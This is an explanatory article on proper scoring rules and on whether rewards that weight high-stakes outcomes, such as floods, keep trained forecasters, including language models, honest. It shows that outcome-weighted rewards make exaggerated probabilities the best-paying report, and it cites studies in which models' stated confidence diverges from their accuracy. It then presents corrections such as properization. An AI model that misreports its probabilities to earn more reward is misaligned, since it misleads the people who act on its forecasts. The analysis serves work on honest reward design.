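# Can rewards that emphasize high-stakes outcomes still keep AI forecasters honest?

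## How a reward can make honest forecasting the best policy

A probability forecast gives each possible outcome of an event a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists flood risk, renewable energy, finance and epidemics among the fields where they are now routine. More recently, developers have begun to train language models as forecasters. The model receives a question and some evidence and outputs a probability. Once the outcome is known, a formula called a scoring rule turns the probability and the outcome into a reward, and training adjusts the model to increase its reward.

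People who train a forecaster rarely care about all outcomes equally. A forecast that misses a catastrophic flood can lead to deaths, while a false alarm in a dry week wastes some sandbags. Trainers may therefore be tempted to make the reward count the flood for more. The mathematics that determines whether they can do this without teaching the forecaster to misstate the odds grew out of weather forecasting around 1950.

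### Scoring rules and propriety

Suppose a forecaster for a river town believes that the chance of no flood in the coming week is 0.90, of a severe flood 0.08 and of a catastrophic flood 0.02. The reward determines whether it reports these probabilities to the town or different ones.

Lump the two floods together for now, so that the belief is a single number, q = 0.10. The forecaster reports some probability p, and y is 1 if a flood comes and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is minus the squared gap between the two:

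reward = −(p − y)²

The Brier score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Meteorologists had been arguing over how to grade forecasts for more than half a century when Brier (1950) took up the problem in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

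The forecaster does not know y when it reports, so it has to weigh the two possible rewards by its own belief. The result is the expected reward:

E(p) = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

Differentiating with respect to the report p gives

E′(p) = 2q(1 − p) − 2(1 − q)p = 2(q − p)

The slope is positive when the report p is below the belief q and negative when p is above q, so the expected reward has a single peak at p = q. Any other report lowers the expected reward by exactly (p − q)². *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) gives the same expression for the discrepancy between report and belief. In the flood case, the expected reward is −0.09 for the honest report of 0.10, −0.13 for a report of 0.30 made as a precaution, and −0.10 for a report of 0.

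The general definition works for any set of outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected reward of a forecaster who reports the distribution P and believes Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. The word "strictly" matters, because a merely proper rule can leave the forecaster indifferent. A rule that pays 1 whenever the outcome with the highest stated probability happens is proper, yet a report of 0.10 and a report of 0.40 earn the same under it. (Much of the newer literature flips the sign and treats scores as penalties to minimise. Nothing of substance changes.)

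Plenty of sensible-looking rules fail the test. The linear score pays the forecaster the probability it gave to what happened: p after a flood, 1 − p after a dry week. Its expected value is

(1 − q) + (2q − 1)p

which is a straight line in p, so the best report always sits at one end. With q = 0.10 the honest report earns 0.82 and a flat zero earns 0.90. A forecaster working for this reward tells the town that there is no risk at all; at a belief of 0.51 it would announce a certain flood. Gneiting and Raftery grant the linear score its intuitive appeal and reject it for this reason.

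Taking the logarithm of the probability fixes this. The log score is log p after a flood and log(1 − p) after a dry week, and the slope of its expected value, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero exactly at p = q. So the log score is strictly proper too. The worst possible Brier score for a yes-or-no event is −1, but the log score has no lower limit, and a forecaster that gives probability zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity. The log score also depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, regardless of how the forecaster divided the rest among the other outcomes.

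### Honest, calibrated, informative

Propriety concerns honesty, the match between what a forecaster reports and what it believes. It is easy to confuse this with the match between the report and what happens. In *What is a good forecast?*, written for meteorologists, Murphy (1993) called the first match "consistency" and the second "quality", and added a third kind of goodness, the forecast's value to its users.

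Calibration is one aspect of a forecast's quality. A forecaster is calibrated if floods follow about 10% of the time when it says 0.10, about 70% of the time when it says 0.70, and so on. A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, point out that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, and that about 30% of such events should not happen.

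Suppose floods strike the town in one week out of ten. A forecaster that gives a probability of 0.10 every week is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. A second forecaster reads the river gauges. It gives 0.01 in four weeks out of five and 0.46 in the fifth, and floods occur at those rates. It is also calibrated, and the town can act on its forecasts. The second forecaster earns a better average Brier score, about −0.058 compared with −0.09 for the first. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the standard way to split an average score into miscalibration, discrimination (how well the forecasts separate risky cases from safe ones) and the inherent uncertainty of the event. Both forecasters have zero miscalibration and face the same uncertainty, so the whole difference in their scores comes from discrimination.

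Honesty is separate from calibration. The gauge reader would be calibrated but dishonest if it hid what it knew and said 0.10 every week. A forecaster that sincerely believes the risk is 30% every week, and says so, is honest but badly calibrated. A proper reward directly discourages dishonesty. It also indirectly encourages better calibration, because a forecaster that learns more accurate probabilities earns more by reporting them.

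In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to search for news and then forecast. They show that its expected shortfall under a strictly proper score is the sum of an information gap and a reporting gap. The information gap is the loss from not finding evidence that was available on the date of the forecast, and the reporting gap is the loss from stating something other than the best forecast given the evidence the model did find. On a test set of events from March to May 2026, training raised the average Brier score of their model, GLM-4.5-Air, from −0.731 to −0.626. These figures use the version of the score for several outcomes, which adds up the squared errors and can fall to −2. When they paired one model's evidence with another model's reading of it, they found gains in both the evidence and the reading.

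### Two tasks and one training method

Researchers apply scoring rules to language models in two settings. The first is event forecasting, as in the flood case. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, along with headlines from before the forecast date. The reward was the Brier score of the probability the model stated. Their best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, averaged −0.190 on 1,265 later questions, better than OpenAI's o1 (−0.202) but worse than the market's own prices (−0.151). *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live environment with the same reward, where a response without a valid probability receives −1, the worst possible score.

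In the second setting, the model answers a question and then states how likely its answer is to be right, which researchers call verbalized confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and add the Brier score of the confidence. They compared this with rewarding correctness alone on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Adding the Brier score cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% with the Brier score and 63.0% without). Damani and colleagues acknowledge that a probability is odd here, because the answer is already right or wrong once the model has written it. The probability describes what a predictor with limited information and computing power can tell.

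The important difference is that a model answering questions chooses the claim on which its confidence is scored, whereas a river forecaster cannot choose whether the river floods. The model can therefore affect its reward through its choice of answer as well as its stated confidence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a training run that, for related reasons, used the Brier score alone for yes-or-no questions and correctness plus the Brier score for free-form ones.

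Both tasks usually rely on reinforcement learning. A language model samples its text, so the same question produces different responses on different tries. Reinforcement learning makes the responses that earned more reward more likely next time and the others less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares responses to the same question. It samples a group of them, averages their rewards, and makes each one more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below that average. (The original version also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which can distort the incentive.) Turtel and colleagues sampled four responses per question. Here is what four reports on the flood would receive under the Brier score, without the division.

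| Reported chance of flood | Push after a dry week | Push after a flood | Average push if floods come 1 week in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.113 | −0.312 | +0.071 |
| 0.10 | +0.106 | −0.219 | +0.073 |
| 0.30 | +0.026 | +0.101 | +0.033 |
| 0.60 | −0.244 | +0.431 | −0.177 |

The honest report of 0.10 never earns the highest reward in a single week, because 0.05 scores better in dry weeks and 0.60 scores better when there is a flood. It earns the most only on average over many questions, and by a small margin over the closest alternative. A proper reward therefore makes honesty the best policy in expectation, but the forecaster still has to learn this from noisy rewards during training.

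### What "honest" means for a language model

It is a familiar idea that a human forecaster has a belief the report should match, but whether a language model has one is contested. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that such models plausibly have degrees of belief but that the evidence is inconclusive. They also doubt the methods used to measure these beliefs. Researchers ask a model for its confidence, count how often it repeats an answer, or read off the probability it assigns to the word "True", but these methods may well all fail to track a belief even if the model has one. Keeling and Street quote an earlier warning that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

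Experiments lend some support to the worry. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions and rated their confidence. They later saw their answers again and chose between giving them to a user and saying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median difference across models and datasets was 0.20 for numerical ratings, 0.13 for ratings in words, and 0.018 for confidence computed from the models' token probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats stated confidence as able to diverge from a signal of accuracy inside the model. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model's decisions fit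 its internal probability better than its words do, so we can't tell from a mismatch between words and behaviour which of them is inaccurate.

None of this affects the theorem, which concerns the report that maximizes expected reward. Ye and colleagues can define their target without mentioning belief, as the best probability that the model's evidence supports. A report is "honest" in this sense if it matches the predictive probability the model can reach with its evidence and abilities. A proper score maximizes the expected reward for that report, but this does not show that the model holds a belief or that a trained model has reached the optimum.

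### Where the stakes can enter

For the river's three outcomes, we can compare the honest forecast with an alarmist one that reports 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, using the log score with natural logarithms.

| Outcome | Belief | Reward for the honest report | Reward for the alarmist report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.223 |
| Severe flood | 0.08 | −2.526 | −2.303 |
| Catastrophic flood | 0.02 | −3.912 | −2.303 |
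| Average, weighted by belief | | −0.375 | −0.431 |

After either kind of flood, the alarmist looks like the better forecaster. The honest forecaster does better overall because of all the dry weeks, which nobody remembers. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe how always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy when the public grades forecasters only after a disaster.

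A trainer who wants the floods to count for more can emphasize them in three ways. The first is to weight the question, deciding in advance that forecasts for this town count five times as much as forecasts for an empty valley. Every possible reward for the town then grows by the same factor, so the best report stays the same. The second is to weight errors around a decision threshold. If the town evacuates whenever the stated risk of catastrophe passes 5%, an error that moves the forecast across that line matters more than an error of the same size between 40% and 45%, and a scoring rule can reflect that. The third and most obvious way is to weight the outcome, multiplying the week's reward by ten if the catastrophic flood arrives. Applied to the table above, this makes the alarmist report earn more on average than the honest one.

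## Multiplying the reward by the importance of what happened

The case for outcome weights is that missing a flood does far more harm than a false alarm, so a reward that treats the two errors alike seems to train the forecaster for the wrong goal. Allen (2023) writes in *Weighted scoringRules* that accuracy arguably matters most for the events that affect users most. Weather services face this problem when they choose which forecasting system to base their public warnings on. In *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather*, Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) reject giving high-impact outcomes more weight in that choice, though they grant that it looks intuitive.

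A second argument for this weighting is that an ordinary proper score gives a forecaster little reason during training to get rare disasters right. If the river forecaster reports a 9% chance of a severe flood and a 1% chance of a catastrophic one, when the true chances are 8% and 2%, its average log score drops only from −0.375 to −0.380. Noise in the training rewards can easily hide a difference that small. With the reward multiplied by ten in weeks with a catastrophic flood, the same error lowers the average reward by about 0.13, almost thirty times as much.

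Econometricians have published a score of exactly this kind. Amisano and Giacomini (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, compare two forecasts by their average weighted log scores:

reward = w(y) · log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability (or probability density, for a continuous quantity) that the forecast gave to the outcome y, and w(y) is a weight that the user chooses. An economist who worries about high inflation can give high-inflation outcomes a large weight and the rest a small one. In the working-paper version, Amisano and Giacomini applied the test to forecasts of US inflation.

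### What the best report becomes

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) pointed out in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* that a forecaster can game this test. The proof is a few lines long and applies to every proper score, including the Brier score.

Write qᵢ for the forecaster's belief in outcome i, wᵢ for the weight on that outcome, and S(p, i) for the ordinary reward when the forecaster reports p and i happens. The expected weighted reward is

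E(p) = Σ wᵢ qᵢ S(p, i)

Let W = Σ wᵢ qᵢ, which is the weight the forecaster expects on average. Dividing and multiplying by W gives

E(p) = W · Σ (wᵢ qᵢ / W) S(p, i)

The numbers wᵢqᵢ/W are never negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. Call it r. The sum is now the ordinary expected reward of a different forecaster, one who believes r. Since S is proper, that forecaster does best by reporting r, and the factor W in front does not depend on the report. So the forecaster who believes q, and earns the weighted reward, also does best by reporting

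rᵢ = wᵢ qᵢ / Σ wⱼ qⱼ

The distribution r is the true distribution q multiplied by the weights and rescaled to add up to 1. For a continuous quantity, an integral replaces the sum. If every outcome of a question has the same weight, the weight cancels and r equals q, so a weight fixed before the outcome is harmless. With unequal weights, a strictly proper score gives the highest expected reward only to a forecaster that reports r instead of q.

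With a weight of 10 on both kinds of flood, the products are 0.90 for no flood, 0.80 for a severe flood and 0.20 for a catastrophic one, which add up to 1.90. The floods make up 1.00 of that total, so a forecaster that believes the chance of flood is 10% gets the best expected score by announcing 52.6%. Under the weighted log score, that report averages −1.81, compared with −2.90 for the honest one.

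| Outcome | Belief | Best report, weight 10 on both floods | Best report, weight 10 on catastrophe only | Best report, weight 0 on no flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 90% | 47.4% | 76.3% | 0% |
| Severe flood | 8% | 42.1% | 6.8% | 80% |
| Catastrophic flood | 2% | 10.5% | 16.9% | 20% |
| Any flood | 10% | 52.6% | 23.7% | 100% |

For a yes-or-no event, the weight multiplies the odds that the forecaster reports. If a flood has a weight of 10, a forecaster who believes the odds of a flood are 1 to 9 reports 10 to 9. A belief of 1% becomes a report of 9%, and a belief of 50% becomes 91%. Near certainty there is little room to exaggerate, so 99% becomes only 99.9%.

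In the last column, "no flood" has zero weight, so a forecaster who believes there is any chance of flood reports it as 100%. The report preserves only the ratio of severe to catastrophic floods that the forecaster expects. If two forecasters both expect four severe floods for every catastrophic one, they submit the same report, even if one thinks the chance of flood is one in ten thousand and the other thinks it is nine in ten.

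This also shows why weighting the reward is the wrong way to account for misses being worse than false alarms. A town that evacuates at a stated 5% risk of catastrophe already does this by setting a low threshold. With a weight of 10 on both floods, the forecaster reports a 10.5% risk of catastrophe when it believes the risk is 2%. The town then evacuates when, by its own standard, it should stay put, because the harm of a miss was counted in both the reported probability and the threshold.

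The weights can do damage even when forecasters are sincere. Diks and colleagues (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, showed that weighted likelihood scores favour forecasts with more probability in the region the weights emphasise. An economist who uses such a score to compare two forecasts of a market crash may therefore pick the worse one because it gives a crash more probability.

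### Judging forecasters only after a disaster

When people look at forecasts only after something terrible has happened, they rank forecasters in the same order as if they had given every other outcome a weight of zero. Lerch and colleagues collected examples from press headlines. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it, with little attention to their other predictions. The earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy in 2009 killed 309 people, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 and upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

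To show what this habit does to a ranking, Lerch and colleagues ran a simulation in which the best forecaster is known in advance. Each of 10,000 cases has a signal, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3. The outcome is the signal plus noise with variance 2/3, so over all cases the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. Three forecasters compete:

- The perfect forecaster sees the signal and reports a normal distribution centred on it, with the correct variance.
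- The unconditional forecaster does not see the signal and reports the standard normal distribution every time.
- The extremist sees the signal but adds 2.5 to it, so that its forecasts are almost always far too high.

Lerch and colleagues scored the centre of each forecast by its squared error, where lower is better. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster, 0.99 for the unconditional one and 6.96 for the extremist. When they kept only the outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%, the errors became 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61 respectively, so the extremist scored best.

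This happens because a very high outcome usually owes a lot to luck. In this set-up, cases with outcome y had an average signal of only y/3. The average outcome in the top 5% is about 2.06, so the perfect forecaster's average forecast for those cases is about 0.69, or 1.4 too low. The extremist's is about 3.19, which is only 1.1 too high. A review restricted to the lucky cases penalizes the perfect forecaster for luck it could not have predicted.

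Reporting a full distribution does not help. The table below gives the results for the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), both written as rewards, so higher is better. The CRPS applies the Brier score to the question "will the outcome be below this level?" at every possible level and adds up the scores.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% | Log score, all cases | Log score, top 5% |
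|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −0.46 | −0.96 | −1.22 | −2.30 |
| Unconditional | −0.57 | −1.48 | −1.42 | −3.03 |
| Extremist | −2.05 | −0.79 | −5.90 | −1.88 |

Proper weighted scores that emphasize the same upper tail put the perfect forecaster back in first place and the extremist last.

The reversal depends on how predictable the outcome is. Lerch and colleagues varied the amount of noise and found that when the signal is strong, the perfect forecaster scores better even on the extreme cases. For squared error, their set-up implies that the extremist scores better only if noise makes up more than about 60% of the outcome's variance. They name macroeconomics and seismology as fields where predictability is probably low enough for the problem to matter.

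That is somewhat reassuring for a reader who wants to catch a crude exaggerator, but less so for a trainer, because training can find small exaggerations as well as large ones. When the signal is strong, with noise making up only a tenth of the variance, a forecaster who adds 0.2 to the signal still scores better than the perfect one on the top 5%.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, the best was a model whose coefficients and volatility drift over time. When they scored only the roughly 10% of quarters with very low growth or very high inflation, a simpler model with fixed coefficients ranked first for growth, and the drifting model fell to third for inflation. Oddly, in those quarters all four models had better CRPS scores for forecasting inflation a year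 ahead than for forecasting it in the current quarter.

A current dispute about AI weather models is somewhat similar. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with the European weather centre's leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do best when the models were tested only on records that occurred, but the AI models generally did better under weighted scores that also count false alarms. The physics-based model predicts records more often and so raises more false alarms, which the first test doesn't count.

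These results do not establish that the AI models are better at extremes. One of the alternative scores, a threshold-weighted squared error, penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size on the other side of the threshold. Biegert and colleagues note that this may encourage overly cautious forecasts, and they found that the AI models predict records too rarely. Their results are more useful for understanding the measures than for choosing a model for a weather service.

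People can still learn from disasters if they select cases by the forecast rather than the outcome. For example, all the weeks in which the forecaster gave a flood more than a 30% chance make a fair sample, because an honest forecaster should look calibrated on them. Lerch and colleagues recommend selecting cases this way for that reason.

### How the same weights get into training data

A dataset can weight outcomes without anyone choosing the weights. For example, someone who checks forecasts of product failures after four months and scores only the products that have failed gives "still working" a weight of zero. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated the failure times of 10,000 products. Two of their forecasters had the same information, but one used it correctly and the other expected products to fail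 too soon. With the CRPS over all products, the correct forecaster averaged −0.495 and the pessimist −0.576, where closer to zero is better. When Taggart and colleagues scored only the products that had failed within four months, about 21% of them, the pessimist did better, with −0.237 against −0.315.

Builders of forecasting datasets for language models can easily make this mistake, because they usually want known answers and so collect questions that have already resolved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. By January 2024 that question could have resolved only as yes, since a no would have to wait until 2036. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for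 the same reason. By the derivation above, a model rewarded on such questions gets the highest reward by giving full probability to whichever answer can arrive early.

These shares are small, and most questions in both datasets may be fine. It is harder to be sure about questions that developers generate from news articles, because newspapers seldom mention unremarkable events that didn't happen. Paleka and colleagues propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test. This removes the zero weight but makes the dataset smaller.

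In *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of deliberately weighting outcomes. They trained a statistical model to correct the UK Met Office's two-day wind forecasts at 124 weather stations. They trained one version with the plain CRPS and another with the CRPS multiplied by a weight that equals 1 for winds above the 90th percentile and shrinks steadily for weaker winds. They adapted this weighting from earlier work on heavy rain.

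On later data, the weighted version's CRPS in strong winds was 26.3% better than the plain version's. But when Wessel and colleagues compared the two versions' forecasts of the probability that the wind would pass the threshold, over all days, the weighted version's Brier score was 18% worse. It predicted strong winds far too often. The model has only eight coefficients for each group of stations, too few for it to plausibly have a strategy. An optimizer produced the exaggeration just by adjusting those coefficients to earn more weighted reward.

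Wessel and colleagues add that oversampling, a common way to handle rare events, has a similar effect. Repeating every flood week ten times in the training data in effect multiplies the reward for those weeks by ten. Many engineers who would hesitate to alter a scoring rule routinely oversample.

### Undoing the distortion afterwards

A defender of outcome weights can reply that none of this matters if users know about the exaggeration. It follows an exact formula, so users can reverse it by dividing each reported probability by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

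qᵢ = (pᵢ / wᵢ) / Σ (pⱼ / wⱼ)

For the flood, a report of 52.6% means odds of 10 to 9. Dividing by the weight of 10 gives odds of 1 to 9, which is the honest forecast of 10%. The reply is correct if the weights are positive, fixed and public, and the forecaster has responded to them perfectly. The report then contains as much information as an honest one.

Each of those conditions can fail. If the trainer never published the weight, a reader can't tell whether the same report of 52.6% reflects a belief of 18.2% (a weight of 5) or 5.3% (a weight of 20). A weight of zero on one outcome makes decoding impossible, because every belief then leads to a report of 100% for the other outcome.

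Weights that vary with the damage are a more likely difficulty, because the trainer cares about damage. Suppose the published rule gives a severe flood a weight of 5 and a catastrophic one a weight of 30, but the forecaster reports only the chance of any flood. Its best report now depends on how bad it expects a flood to be. It would report 52.6% if it believed the chance of a flood was 18.2% and any flood would be severe, or if it believed the chance was 3.6% and any flood would be catastrophic. A town official who knows the rule still cannot tell which of these the forecaster believes unless it reports the chances of severe and catastrophic floods separately.

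The last condition, that the model responds perfectly to the weights, is doubtful for any model that is still learning. For example, a language model that believes a flood has a 10% chance might report 35% partway through training, when it has only partly learned to exaggerate. Decoding would turn that 35% into 5.1%, because the formula is for a complete exaggeration. The user would then underestimate the flood risk, even though the reward was designed to emphasize floods. A trainer who knows the weights can build the inversion into the reward instead of leaving it to users, so that the forecaster's expected reward is highest when it reports what it believes.

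## Correcting the multiplied score so that honesty pays again

The town could pay its forecaster by the weighted score, with floods counting ten times, and hire an accountant who knows the weights. The forecaster tells the accountant how likely it thinks a flood is, and the town publishes that probability. To settle the payment, the accountant works out which report would earn the most for someone with that belief and submits that report for scoring. The forecaster then has no reason to exaggerate, because the accountant already exaggerates by the amount that earns the forecaster the most.

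Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, show that the same trick turns nearly any improper score into a proper one.

### The theorem and its proof

Let S be the flawed reward, and let S(P, Q) again be the expected reward of a forecaster who reports P and believes Q. Suppose that every belief Q has a best report Q*, which means that S(Q*, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P. The properized score pays a forecaster who reports P whatever the flawed score would have paid for P*:

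S*(P, y) = S(P*, y)

The theorem is that S* is proper. Take a forecaster who believes Q. If it reports Q, the scorer substitutes Q* and the expected reward is S(Q*, Q). If it reports something else, P, the scorer substitutes P* and the expected reward is S(P*, Q). But Q* earns at least as much as any other report under the belief Q, and P* is one of those other reports. So

S*(P, Q) = S(P*, Q) ≤ S(Q*, Q) = S*(Q, Q)

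and lying gains nothing. The proof assumes nothing about S except that best reports exist.

The idea predates its name. Dawid and Musio describe a more general version in which the scorer uses the forecast to make a decision, such as whether to evacuate, and scores the forecaster on how well that decision turns out. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) calls a result of this kind a "revelation principle", an economics term for schemes that carry out a person's best strategy for them so that they can tell the truth.

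For a yes-or-no forecast where a flood has a weight of 10, the scorer multiplies the reported odds of a flood by 10, so it treats a report of 10% as 52.6%. In the table, the forecaster believes the chance of a flood is 10%, and the scorer multiplies the Brier score by 10 after a flood.

| Reported chance of flood | Chance the scorer substitutes | Reward after a dry week | Reward after a flood | Average reward |
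|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.5% | −0.119 | −4.293 | −0.536 |
| 10% | 52.6% | −0.277 | −2.244 | −0.474 |
| 30% | 81.1% | −0.657 | −0.358 | −0.627 |
| 52.6% | 91.7% | −0.842 | −0.068 | −0.764 |

The last row shows a forecaster that still exaggerates as it would have under the uncorrected score. The scorer exaggerates its report again, to 91.7%, which leaves the forecaster worse off.

Floods still count for more after the correction. Reporting 5% instead of an honest 10% worsens the average score by 0.063, 25 times as much as under the ordinary Brier score. For yes-or-no events, the corrected score is equivalent to a threshold weight that concentrates on low probabilities. The published number is now the forecaster's own estimate, so the town can apply its evacuation threshold without counting the harm of a miss twice, and nobody has to infer a half-trained model's estimate from its reports.

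The scorer needs enough of the forecast to work out the best report. If the weights depend on how severe a flood is, the scorer cannot do this for a model that states only the chance of any flood, just as the town official could not decode such a report. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Focusing on regions of interest in forecast evaluation*, encounter the same difficulty with point forecasts. A scorer given only the expected river level cannot work out what level the forecaster expects if there is a flood.

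*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) warns that the best report can be hard to compute for elaborate scores, even when the full forecast is known. With outcome weights, the best report is easy to compute because its formula takes one line.

### When the unimportant outcomes have zero weight

Write pᵢ for the reported probability of outcome i. The corrected version of an outcome-weighted score is

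wᵢ · S(r, i), where rᵢ = wᵢpᵢ / Σ wⱼpⱼ

The scorer computes the exaggerated forecast r, scores it, and multiplies that score by the weight of what happened. For the log score this gives

wᵢ log(wᵢpᵢ / Σ wⱼpⱼ) = wᵢ log(pᵢ / Σ wⱼpⱼ) + wᵢ log wᵢ

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so dropping it leaves the incentives unchanged. The rest is the conditional likelihood score, which Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008) had already proposed, using a different argument, in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*. They imagined first learning whether the outcome lies in the region of interest, and then learning what it is. The conditional score leaves out the first stage. With a weight of 1 on both kinds of flood and 0 on dry weeks, the score is zero after a dry week. After a flood, it is the logarithm of the share of the total flood probability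 that the forecaster gave to the kind of flood that came.

In a simulation, Diks and colleagues drew 10,000 series of 2,000 observations from a standard normal distribution. They compared the true distribution with a fatter-tailed one on outcomes below −2.5, which occur about 12 times per series. The weighted log score almost always ranked the fat-tailed forecast first, while the conditional score favoured the true one.

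However, the conditional score ignores the overall probability that a forecast gives to flooding. Compare the honest forecast for the river (0.90, 0.08 and 0.02) with one that gives 0.50 to no flood, 0.40 to a severe flood and 0.10 to a catastrophic one. Both put four-fifths of their flood probability on severe floods and one-fifth on catastrophic ones, so both earn 0 after a dry week, −0.223 after a severe flood and −1.609 after a catastrophic one. Their scores will be identical however much data is collected, yet a town that evacuates at a 5% risk of catastrophe would evacuate only on the second forecast.

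Diks and colleagues point out this weakness and note that the probability of an outcome landing in the tail matters for managing risk. A model trained on this reward alone could learn what kind of flood to expect, but the reward would not train it to predict how likely a flood is.

The same correction works for other scores. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, describe a corrected CRPS for outcomes above a threshold. It counts only the cases where the outcome passes the threshold, and judges the forecast by what it predicted for the outcome given that it would pass. (They call such scores "outcome-weighted", although the correction is already built in.) A newspaper can therefore review forecasters only after a flood without rewarding exaggeration, provided it grades them only on how severe they predicted a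 flood would be if one occurred.

The zero weight causes the blind spot. If every outcome has a positive weight, dividing the rescaled forecast by the weights recovers the original. Different forecasts therefore stay different after rescaling, so a strictly proper score remains strictly proper after the correction. With a weight of 10 on both floods and 1 on dry weeks, the corrected log score averages −1.81 for the honest forecast and −2.75 for the one that puts the chance of a flood at 50%.

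Brehmer and Gneiting use the same argument for scores that are improper for other reasons. For example, a trainer might cube the gap between forecast and outcome instead of squaring it. A forecaster who believes the chance of a flood is 10% then does best by reporting 25%. Since different beliefs have different best reports, the properized version is strictly proper.

de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, conclude that properization is not a viable way to keep a score strictly proper. They are right about weights that fall to zero outside a region, which is the case they care about most, but the conclusion is too sweeping for weights that are positive everywhere.

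In practice, a very small positive weight is not much better than zero. If dry weeks have a weight of 0.01 and floods a weight of 1, reporting a 50% chance of flood instead of an honest 10% lowers the average corrected log score by only 0.011, compared with 0.368 when both weights are 1. The honest report is still the unique best one, but noise during training could easily hide such a small advantage.

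### Adding a second score for the region

The conditional score rewards only correct proportions within the region of interest, so Holzmann and Klar add an ordinary proper score for the forecast of whether the outcome will fall in that region. This second score rewards the right total probability for the region. An honest report maximizes both scores, and the proportions and the total together determine the probability of every outcome in the region.

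Suppose the second score is the log score. After a severe flood, the honest forecaster gets log 0.8 for the kind of flood and log 0.1 for the flood itself, for a total of log 0.08. The average reward is −0.375 for the honest forecast and −0.743 for the one that gives floods 50%. In this example the repaired score is the ordinary log score, because "no flood" is the only outcome outside the region. If the forecaster also divided the dry weeks into low, normal and high water, the repaired score would ignore that division and would be the censored score.

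The blind spot shows up in real data. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2017), an earlier paper by Holzmann and Klar, compared two models' forecasts of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. One model treated gains and losses symmetrically, and the other allowed them to differ. On days when the index fell by at least 1%, about 12% of the total, the conditional score barely separated the models (the test statistic was 0.41, and about 2 is the usual threshold for significance). Adding the log score raised the statistic to 2.04 in favour of the asymmetric model, possibly because the models differed mainly in how often they expected such a fall. On days with gains of at least 1%, however, the conditional score separated the models more clearly than the repaired score did (3.45 compared with 2.79), so ignoring the frequency doesn't always weaken a test.

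The second score need not be the log score. Holzmann and Klar show that another choice leads to a rule that Pelenis proposed in 2014. Written as a reward, it is

wᵢ log pᵢ + wᵢ − Σ wⱼpⱼ

The first term is the multiplied log score, which on its own gave the forecaster a reason to misreport. The sum at the end subtracts the weighted probabilities in the report, whichever outcome occurs, so putting more probability on floods now increases the penalty. For a forecaster that believes qᵢ, the slope of the expected reward with respect to pᵢ is wᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1). This is zero exactly when pᵢ = qᵢ, so the best report matches the forecaster's beliefs regardless of the weights.

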